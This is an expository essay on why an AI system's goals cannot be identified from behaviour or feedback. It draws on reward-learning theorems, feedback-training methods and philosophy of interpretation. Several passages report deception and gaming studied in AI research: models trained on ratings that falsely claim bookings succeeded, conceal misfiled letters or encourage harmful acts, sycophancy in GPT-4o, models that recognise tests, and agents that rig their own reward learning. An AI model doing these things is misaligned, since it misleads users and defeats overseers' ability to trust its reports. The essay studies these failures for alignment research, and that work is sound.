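For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. Suppose the user always leaves important letters at the top. Apart from the natural explanation, at least four others fit:

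- The user wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The user gets a reward for each action simply because it is the one they take.
- The user gets a penalty for each of those actions and always chooses the worst option.
- The user wants the exact opposite of what the natural explanation says and pursues it with a planner that reverses every goal.

Observing the person in more environments doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation. They also show that, whatever the machine does, some reward fits the person's behavior and makes the machine's regret at least half the maximum possible.

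Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the hypothesis that someone wants the opposite of everything they pursue, even though that hypothesis sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds only two minus signs to that program. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the habit explanation contains hardly anything else.

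They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these odd ones, because it has to separate preferences from biases in detail. For example, experiments have found that people will pay different amounts for goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number. A reasonable explanation would have to account for how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite, provided the programming language can express basic operations such as negation briefly.

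Breaking the tie takes assumptions that the behavior doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's point that descriptions of what is don't imply what ought to be. One such assumption is that people tend to choose what serves their reward. The noise model for comparisons is a precise form of it. This assumption excludes the reversed explanations and the one based on habit, but not a reward for doing whatever one does, since a person with that reward would be perfectly rational. Excluding that explanation requires an assumption about the reward, such as Amin and Singh's that it depends only on states. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest using people's judgments, which often agree, about when others are being irrational.

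An assumption of this kind only has to be roughly right for some purposes. Skalse and Abate show that a machine using the standard noise model will find the best policy if the person has some chance of choosing any action but chooses the best ones most often in every situation. To rank all policies correctly, the machine can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are. A model that assumes perfect choices leaves no room for error. A user who usually puts off unpleasant letters, and wishes they didn't, fails even the weakest of these conditions, so the machine would conclude that the user prefers to put them off.

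The machine could ask, and the user might say, "I keep putting these off, but I shouldn't." This helps if the machine assumes that people's statements about their own mistakes are mostly true. But a policy covers what people say as well as what they do, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to answers too. The machine still needs an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want.

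A machine that interacts with people can also change their behavior and then misread the result. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative ads and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Even a machine that considers this conclusion unlikely might have a reason to manipulate. Suppose it can score 10 by serving the reward the user probably has. If it instead pushes the user toward a goal that is very easy to satisfy, it scores 200 if the user really wanted that goal and 9 otherwise. If the machine gives the easy goal a probability of 1%, manipulation has an expected score of 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, which is more than 10.

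### Acting before the reward is known

Most methods for learning rewards pick one reward that fits the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst result, over all the rewards that fit, is least bad:

x = argmin over options x of [max over remaining rewards r of loss(r, x)]

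The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for the purpose at hand. The machine can act if this loss is small, but should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee if it is large.

In their simulation, a person likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees, and a program has to estimate how strongly the person prefers one route along a road to another. The true strength is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the rewards that still fit the feedback imply a strength anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The program reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most half the range, 0.82. A method that picked any reward that fits could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The program's estimate was quite close, but the range includes zero, so the feedback hadn't settled which route the person preferred.

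This rule favors leaving the landlord's letter at the top. Wrongly leaving it there gives the user a longer list, but wrongly filing it may lose them the lease. The rule works only if the true reward is among the candidates. It can also make a machine very cautious, because an unlikely candidate counts as much as a likely one.

When mistakes are irreversible, a machine may do better to ask a person what to do than what they want. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action it takes has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. It never observes the probabilities and learns only the mentor's actions.

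They first prove that if the share of situations in which the agent asks falls toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. For example, suppose the situations are divided into 10,000 groups. In each group, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one group doesn't help the agent identify it in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million situations has to guess in at least 90% of the groups. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it takes about 450,000 small risks, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

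Fewer questions suffice under two conditions. One, which also holds in the example, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and L is a constant. The example violates the other condition, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Simple enough here means that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations vary randomly enough. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions the policies in a class can produce.

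Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero over time, as does the share of situations in which it asks the mentor for help. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of possible policies and mostly follows them. It occasionally asks at random to update the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, it also asks whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering.

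The number of questions can still be large. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound for T situations grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Without constants and logarithms, the bound for a million situations is 100,000 questions when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. These are upper limits, and a practical system might need far fewer. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, but the email user is sometimes unreachable.

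In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward. They illustrate the need for help with a choice between two unlabeled actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. No agent can learn which is which by trying both, because it can't undo the first choice. They prove that, with a mentor and under similar conditions, an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its questions become rarer, even if it never sees exactly the same situation twice.

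This is a strong form of ambiguity tolerance. The agent in the 2024 paper behaves the same way whatever the risks are, so its guarantee holds for every pattern of risk that meets the similarity condition, and it never has to find out which pattern is true. The tradeoff is that the agent is only about as safe as its mentor.

### Inferring the machine's reward

In all these results, a learner infers the reward of whoever produces the data. The email assistant is the learner when it studies the user, but it produces the data when an observer studies its behavior. The same mathematics applies in both cases, though its assumptions can be much harder to defend when a machine produces the data.

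The framework of Skalse and colleagues applies here if the assistant has a reward and its behavior depends on that reward in a known way. For the approval rival, this means the leftover ambiguity is harmless while the user checks everything, but the assistant's behavior during that period can't show what it will do once the checking stops.

Amin and Singh's approach looks even better suited to machines than to people. A developer can copy an assistant, put it in a thousand invented mailboxes, and include letters that it has misfiled and that nobody will ever notice. But their proof relies on the assumptions that the assistant pursues a single reward as well as possible and that this reward stays the same in every environment. The Mythos 5 replay gives reasons to doubt both, since the model's answers did not match its conduct and later models often suspected a test. If an assistant can recognize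 tests, an unnoticed mistake in a test and one in real use are different states for it. Even unlimited testing would then not determine the reward in real use, just as it does not determine the reward for any other event missing from the data. The possibility that every state has the same reward also deserves more attention with AI systems than with people, because we can safely assume that a person wants something, but some AI systems may have no goal of the relevant kind.

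Comparisons can help identify the reward behind the assistant's conduct only if its answers depend on that same reward. Training on people's ratings gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies fully to machines. The assumptions that let us choose between equally good explanations of a person's behavior rest partly on shared human judgments about what counts as a mistake, and observers have no such agreement about an unfamiliar system. But unlike with a person, they can look inside it. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the stronger hand. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, an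 observer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior to estimate its chance of winning. But this works only if a variable named after the probability of winning represents that probability. A neural network doesn't have named variables, so the observer would first have to work out what its internal states represent.

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues compare an agent's actions with its mentor's, so they don't identify the agent's goal. They also apply to a particular algorithm that is programmed to query its mentor. A trained network that had learned to do this might query its mentor in familiar situations but stop in those where its goal differs from the mentor's.

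Lazzati and Metelli's rule is useful to an observer who can't tell which goal a system has, as long as the true goal is among those considered. A company that can't tell whether its assistant aims at approval could choose a role for it in which either goal would do little harm. The company could also have separate software send users a daily list of every letter the assistant filed. If users read the list, either kind of assistant would have a reason to report its mistakes, but the company still wouldn't know which kind it has.

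## Learning from user feedback after deployment

A developer can make a correction last by training the email assistant on the conversation, though this could also change the assistant's standing goal. The developer has to turn a remark such as "Leave anything that only I can decide at the top" into a numerical adjustment, then decide which future jobs the adjustment should affect.

### Training on the user's next message

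Most conversations contain no rating, but a user's next message often shows what was wrong with the previous answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train directly on these messages. A language model can often improve an answer once it has seen the user's complaint, and their method, SDPO, relies on this.

Suppose the model has read a conversation x and written an answer y, and the user has replied with a message o. The developer runs the same model over the same answer again, this time with o in the prompt, and compares the two probabilities of each token (a word or part of a word). Token i gets the score:

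Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the assistant wrote that it had "filed" the landlord's letter, the model might have assigned that word a probability of 0.6 at the time but only 0.15 once the user's complaint is in its context. The word's score would be log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.39. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores. When the user changes the subject by asking for 27 × 4, the scores are close to zero.

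The same update also follows from minimizing a distance:

loss = Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, o, earlier tokens))

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second distribution stays fixed during each update, so training moves the model's predictions without the reply toward its predictions with it. Researchers call this self-distillation because the same model is both teacher and student.

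Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 examples, each containing a conversation, the model's answer and the user's reply. The answers came from older GPT models, so the models being trained learned from feedback on another system's answers. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

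| Training data | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Math and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| 14,000 conversations selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| 14,000 random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

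The gains are modest, and random conversations produce even smaller ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on open-ended answers, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got worse at math and coding.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In one run, the simulated user liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its style. The same language model simulated the user and judged the summaries, which probably made the task easier than satisfying a real person.

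The reversal fits two accounts of what the training changed. The model may always have had the goal of doing what the user wants, and learned first one fact about the user and then another. Or it may have acquired a tendency to write briefly, which further training replaced with the opposite tendency. To look for the difference, a tester could have a new user ask the model trained on brevity for detailed answers. A model with the first goal should comply at once, while one with a fixed tendency might keep its answers short.

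Kleine Buening and colleagues offer an idealized argument that their method maximizes the user's hidden reward r. It assumes that users choose replies according to how rewarding they are, and that the model treats a reply as Bayes' rule would. Then, averaged over the user's possible replies:

log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The normalizing term Z depends on the answer y, so maximizing the whole expression isn't quite the same as maximizing r. If long answers usually draw the complaint "too long," then by Bayes' rule the complaint makes it more likely that the answer was long, so training under the Bayesian assumption would reinforce long answers. The actual method avoids this by prompting the model to use the reply as a guide to a better answer, so the direction of the update comes from how the model already interprets complaints.

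Under the same assumptions, an answer's average score depends only on the replies it tends to receive. If the user thanks the assistant equally warmly whether it files a letter correctly or misfiles it, both outcomes get the same score.

### Deciding how far a correction should reach

A single message can contain a correction, a personal preference and a new request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, argue that these should change a model to different extents. Their system, SLIFT, has the model split each message into separate points and sort them by their relation to the original task. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy task x, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also satisfy point c. The system uses three labels:

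- Fix, if V(x; c) = V(x), so that every valid answer has to satisfy the point
- Spec, if V(x; c) contains some but not all of V(x), so that the point is compatible with the task but optional
- Null, if the point is ambiguous, unrelated, in conflict with the task, or a request for something else

In the paper's example, a factual correction and a length limit are Fixes, a request for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null.

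SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. The first learns from Fixes by self-distillation, which makes them part of the model's default behavior. The second learns from Specs. Given a task and the first adapter's answer, it either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement. Null points don't train the model to do anything new.

The user's remark about the landlord's letter could receive any of the three labels. If "keep my inbox clear" meant nothing should be overlooked, every valid way of doing the job leaves such letters visible, and the remark is a Fix. If it meant the list should be empty, the remark conflicts with the task and is Null. If the request left the treatment of such letters open, the remark is a Spec. The system can't choose a label without already having the correct interpretation of the original request,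 which is what the user was trying to explain.

The remark underdetermines what the system should learn. It fits a rule about landlords, about all decisions, for this user only, or for everyone, and the developer's sorting rule determines which one applies. SLIFT's sorting prompt, for example, tells the model not to treat a user's later statement as evidence of what the task required. This precaution is sensible because otherwise every passing preference could become a general requirement. But it also means the system can't use "You missed the point of what I asked" as evidence of what the user had asked. A developer who gave such statements more weight would train a different assistant on the same conversations.

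Experiments with Qwen3-8B show that the sorting matters considerably. Li and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 real exchanges and measured how often a judge preferred its open-ended answers to a reference model's.

| Treatment of the feedback | Preferred answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.5% |
| Full SLIFT | 47.7% |
| Fixes and Specs both change default behavior | 44.6% |
| The system sorts points without seeing the task | 44.3% |
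| Self-distillation on whole messages | 41.8% |

Treating optional refinements as defaults removed almost all of the gain. In another variant, the second adapter never learned when to leave an answer unchanged, and the model's instruction-following score fell from 86.4% to 72.2%.

Self-distillation on whole messages made the model worse in Li and colleagues' experiments, although it had helped in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments. The two teams selected their conversations differently, and Li and colleagues trained only an adapter, so the comparison doesn't show which result is more typical. It does suggest that the benefit depends on the setup.

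Only 19% of the points in these real messages counted as Fixes, with 43% Specs and 38% Null. A separate model checked samples of the labels and agreed with 83 to 85% of them. Because the checker used the same three categories, its agreement shows that models can apply the rule fairly consistently, but not that the rule matches what users meant.

Another approach keeps several interpretations of the user's preferences open. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, object that self-distillation on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences a model has learned. Their system writes hypotheses about the user, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as conversations accumulate. It did better than plain self-distillation in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a few percentage points or less. A developer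 can read this list to see which interpretations remain. But the list describes the user, so it doesn't show which standing goal the assistant has.

### Why ratings cannot exclude the approval rival

User ratings measure approval. If two assistants are equally skilled, the one that aims at approval should be rated at least as highly in every case as the one that aims at what the user wants. Good ratings are therefore never evidence against the hypothesis that an assistant aims at approval, however many the developer collects.

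They can even count in its favor. Suppose the email assistant does 1,000 jobs and makes a mistake in 20 of them that the user won't notice. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the other jobs whatever the assistant's goal. If it reports a mistake, they give a thumbs-up only 40% of the time, but if it keeps quiet, they give one 90% of the time. The expected totals are:

reporting: 980 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4 = 890

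keeping quiet: 980 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.9 = 900

A developer who compared the two versions by their ratings would release the one that keeps quiet, and training a single assistant on the ratings would push it toward keeping quiet too. If earlier training had not determined which of the two goals the assistant had, training on these 20 jobs might settle the question in favor of approval. If the assistant already had the intended goal, enough of this training could replace that goal.

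A low rating can be better evidence about an assistant's goal than a high one. If an assistant reports a mistake and gets a thumbs-down, that is evidence against the hypothesis that its goal is approval, because an assistant with that goal would be unlikely to report the mistake. But the developer can't distinguish this thumbs-down from any other without knowing what the assistant reported.

In April 2025, after a comparison of this kind, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in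 check.

Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began restoring an earlier version three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

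The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same ratings that training had pushed up. OpenAI learned more from early usage and users' comments, which led it to conclude within two days of the release that something was wrong. This feedback could reveal what the ratings missed because a person may like each flattering answer and still object to the pattern.

The incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its assessment early. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o aimed at approval, because a habit of agreeing would have produced the same answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But sycophancy may not originate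 in feedback, since the paper also cites evidence of it in models before any training on feedback. Another researcher could not reproduce that result with OpenAI's models.

Agreement with a user can also be reasonable, since the user may have information the model lacks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Models that adopt the user's position more often also tend to adopt the reliable source's more often, so a model that resists its user more may just be less likely to change its position for any source. A model that changed its position only for its user would fit the rival explanation, that it seeks approval, better than one that did so for everybody.

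### Cases that would separate the two goals

To test for the approval rival, a developer needs cases in which the user would approve of something they wouldn't want if they knew the facts, and the developer has to know those facts. The table gives four such cases for the email assistant.

| Case | An assistant that aims at what the user wants | An assistant that aims at approval |
|---|---|---|
| It has misfiled a letter, and the user won't notice | Reports the mistake | Keeps quiet |
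| Its reply to the landlord failed to send, and the user can't see the error | Says so | Claims success or changes the subject |
| A plan will cause trouble, but only after the user has rated the work | Warns the user | Leaves the trouble out |
| The user is pleased to think that the lease is settled, but it isn't | Corrects the user | Agrees |

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a situation much like the second case by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, but the model's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the model mentions the error. After training, the model often told users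 that the booking had gone through, and at other times it tried to talk them out of the trip.

Someone who wants a ticket doesn't want a false report that they have one, so this behavior counts against the hypothesis that the model aimed at what the user wanted. In another setting, users told a model acting as a therapist that they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them. This case is less clear because the model may have been seeking approval, but one that aimed to give users what they wanted at that moment might have done the same.

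The therapist experiments provide evidence that the model had learned more than a general habit of encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. An assistant that aimed at approval would behave this way, although a set of habits triggered by particular descriptions could also explain it. The harmful behaviors often carried over to settings the model hadn't trained on, which makes a narrow set of habits less likely.

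The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Williams and colleagues found that it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when they had made that hard to argue. Either the reasoning was sincere and training had distorted the model's beliefs about what was good for people, or training had taught the model to give justifications it didn't believe. Williams and colleagues note that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

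Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training data, even as much as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the therapist model's harmful behavior. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had missed most of the problem. The second remedy used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

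A filter like this gives the developer information that the user lacks, but the assistant may now aim at whatever satisfies both the user and the filter, and only cases that fool both would reveal this. Waiting longer before asking for a rating has a similar limit. It would expose the lie about the booking once the traveler reached the airport, but not a misfiled letter that nobody ever finds.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and describe some of their settings as unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of users with exploitable reactions is enough to cause the problem. Simulated users can also distort how a conversation develops. In *PRISM-X* (2026), real people and models reinforced each other's sycophancy. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from the start, and when they became more so, the models became less so. Simulated feedback is also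 unusually clear. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks they examined but only 50% of the real ones. The booking experiment therefore shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it does so with real customers.

### Learning about a target and moving it

A model that can't book a flight can still get a good rating by getting the user to stop wanting to fly, which changes the preference it was supposed to serve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally distinguishes this from learning. The agent in the paper learns its reward function while acting to maximize it. For each complete history h of the agent's actions and observations, the learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R.

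The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Otherwise it is influenceable. The process is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will learn:

sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × E[R | h] is the same for every policy

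Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The paper's main example is a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines the child's reward function. A child who learns the banker reward gets 10 for being a banker, and a child who learns the doctor reward gets 1 for being a doctor. The type of process depends on what the parents would say.

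| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

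If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the family, and the child discovers it by asking either of them. If the parents answer independently, the child can't favor banking in advance by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents disagree, that choice determines the result. Nothing about the family then makes either career the right one, because asking the mother would make banking certain, asking the father would make medicine certain, and one fact can't support both conclusions.

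In the riggable case, the child knows what each parent will say and can choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under both reward functions, because it lowers the reward for a banker from 10 to 9 and for a doctor from 1 to 0.

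Armstrong and colleagues also simulated this choice on a small grid, with money in one direction, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 points per step. When both parents were certain to say "doctor," the agent avoided them. Until it asked, its learning process treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it went for the money, with an expected score of 4.9. By the standard both parents would have given, it scored −0.1. An email assistant could have a similar reason not to ask about the landlord's letter if the answer might commit it to a harder job.

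Unriggable learning can go wrong too. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that color. Before the toss, the agent can switch the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Each color is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the switch because losing is much easier.

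When learning is uninfluenceable, a user's answers are evidence about a target that already existed, and they can narrow down what it is. When learning is riggable, the agent picks the target through its choice of question. Suppose a user has no settled wish about letters like the landlord's, and the wording of a question can sway them. If filing is easier for the assistant, it has a reason to choose the wording that leads to filing. If the user would decide the same way however the assistant asked, the answer would still reveal a fact about them, even though they had not yet made the decision.

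Armstrong and colleagues propose to make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the target counterfactually. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If its target is instead what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note gains it nothing. For the email assistant, the target could be what the user would have said if asked a neutral question.

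This remedy requires the designer to choose the counterfactual. In the grid experiment, the default was to walk to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Its expected score was 5.2 points by its own measure, but only 2.45 by the mother's answer. If the default had been to walk to the father, asking him would have been the right choice.

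The remedy also conflicts with the purpose of learning after deployment. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. In self-distillation, for example, the training target depends on the user's next message, which depends on what the assistant just said. Corrections during use are valuable because the designer didn't foresee everything, but leaving the system open to them also lets the assistant's behavior influence what it learns.

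Users can also change without any steering. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Only some of the models had personal information about the participants in their context. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Talking to it could also affect how willing they said they were to seek advice from other people. Nobody retrained the models during the study, so any rise in ratings over the five days could have come entirely from changes in the users.

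A designer who has decided whose answer counts, and under what conditions, must still specify what the agent's instructions refer to. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the agent is supposed to learn by asking a parent, someone must define "asking" and "parent." If a leading question counts as asking, the agent can follow the definition exactly and still choose the answer it gets.

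## The argument that answers are only more data to interpret

A designer who defines "asking" for an agent has to use other words to do it, and the agent could misread those words too. If this problem never ends, a user could answer an assistant's questions forever without settling what its goal is about. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

- An answer is one more sign, such as a line of text.
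- A sign bears on what a goal is about only under some interpretation of the sign.
- Any deviant interpretation of the goal can be extended to cover the answer.

So no series of answers excludes every deviant interpretation. The formal results on the limits of reward learning assume that the machine understands what people tell it, but under this argument the meaning of the answers is also in doubt.

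### Three rounds of clarification

Suppose an observer suspects that the email assistant's task goal is a "quclear" inbox, which is the same as a clear one except that the list must be empty once the mailbox has reached 200,000 messages. The user's mailbox is still small, and the user tries to remove the doubt by explaining what they meant.

| What the user writes | The deviant reading |
|---|---|
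| "Clear" means that I don't overlook anything that needs a reply. | In a mailbox that has reached 200,000 messages, to overlook a message is to leave it on the list. |
| I mean "overlook" in the same sense for large mailboxes as for small ones. | Two uses of "overlook" have the same sense if both follow the rule just given. |
| If the mailbox reaches 250,000 messages, leave the landlord's letter at the top. | In a mailbox of that size, to leave a letter at the top is to file it. |

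An assistant with these readings would accept everything the user wrote and still empty the list once the mailbox reached 200,000 messages. The readings are absurd, but they fit the whole record, because the assistant has never worked in a mailbox that large.

A tester could give a copy of the assistant 250,000 messages. If the copy leaves the landlord's letter at the top, someone who still favors a deviant goal can raise the threshold to 300,000, but doing so concedes that the test ruled out the original hypothesis. They can instead keep the original hypothesis and insist that the copy made a mistake by its own standard. Only the second reply treats the assistant's conduct, like the user's words, as still needing interpretation.

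### Quine's field linguist

In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations. The linguist also has to guess which replies mean yes and which mean no, for example by repeating people's own remarks back to them and assuming that the usual response means yes.

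Suppose the linguist can tell the speaker's yes from no and asks as many questions as they like. "Gavagai" could still apply to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and parts, and nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at a part of it.

The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to suggest that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the question contains a local expression that the linguist has translated as "is the same as." If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as," then "gavagai" could still mean a rabbit part. Quine thought translators could always make such compensating changes, and concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed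 to say, with no further fact making one of them correct.

The rabbit example is less worrying for goals than it looks. "There is a rabbit in the garden" and "there is an attached rabbit part in the garden" are true in the same circumstances, so the same events would satisfy a goal of bringing about either. In *Gavagai again*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2007) describes Quine as claiming that the rival schemes change what "rabbit" applies to without much affecting which sentences are true. "Clear" and "quclear," by contrast, require different actions in a large mailbox. Quine's general thesis does extend to whole sentences, though, and he thought that translations could diverge more for sentences with weaker links to observation, which include "The user got what they really wanted."

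In 1975 Gareth Evans replied that Quine had considered too little of the language. If "rabbit" applies to attached rabbit parts, a translator also has to decide what "white" applies to, and Williams sets out the trouble with each option:

- If "white" applies to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot counts as a white rabbit, because the foot is a white rabbit part.
- If it applies to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right but "white house" comes out wrong.
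- If it applies to parts of any white thing, the brown rabbit counts as white again, because its white foot is part of a white thing, namely the foot.

Jerry Fodor added that a rabbit's ear is both part of a rabbit and part of an ear, so the scheme seems to imply that something is both a rabbit and an ear.

The deviant readings of the user's messages similarly become harder to maintain as the conversation gets longer. If the user adds "and don't file it," someone who reads "leave it at the top" as "file it" must also reinterpret "file," then "folder," and then whatever the user later writes about what the folders contain. But Evans conceded that he had tried only some plausible schemes and could not rule out all of them.

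Williams constructs more careful rival schemes. In one, "rabbit" applies to momentary stages of rabbits, and a stage counts as having run earlier if a suitably related earlier stage runs. This handles the past tense, which Evans had thought a problem for stages. Williams covers only a fragment of English and doesn't think anyone could prove that every sentence keeps its truth value. So neither side has shown how many schemes would preserve truth values across a complete language.

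### Rules for reading rules

Kripke's regress is the main support for the premise that a sign bears on a goal only under an interpretation. In this regress, the skeptic reinterprets each rule offered to explain the previous one.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply the argument to machines. They argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so designers cannot secure good behavior by adding rules. If a machine that collects paperclips starts stealing them, its designers can forbid theft, but it may then find another method they dislike. They also give the example of the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a team linked arms in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule prohibited it, but it was dangerous and dull, so the rules were changed.

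These examples don't quite establish the premise. The players who formed the wedge knew what a touchdown was and had found a new way to score one. The thieving machine has more paperclips, as its designers asked. Both cases show that people can ask for the wrong thing, but not that what they asked for had no definite meaning.

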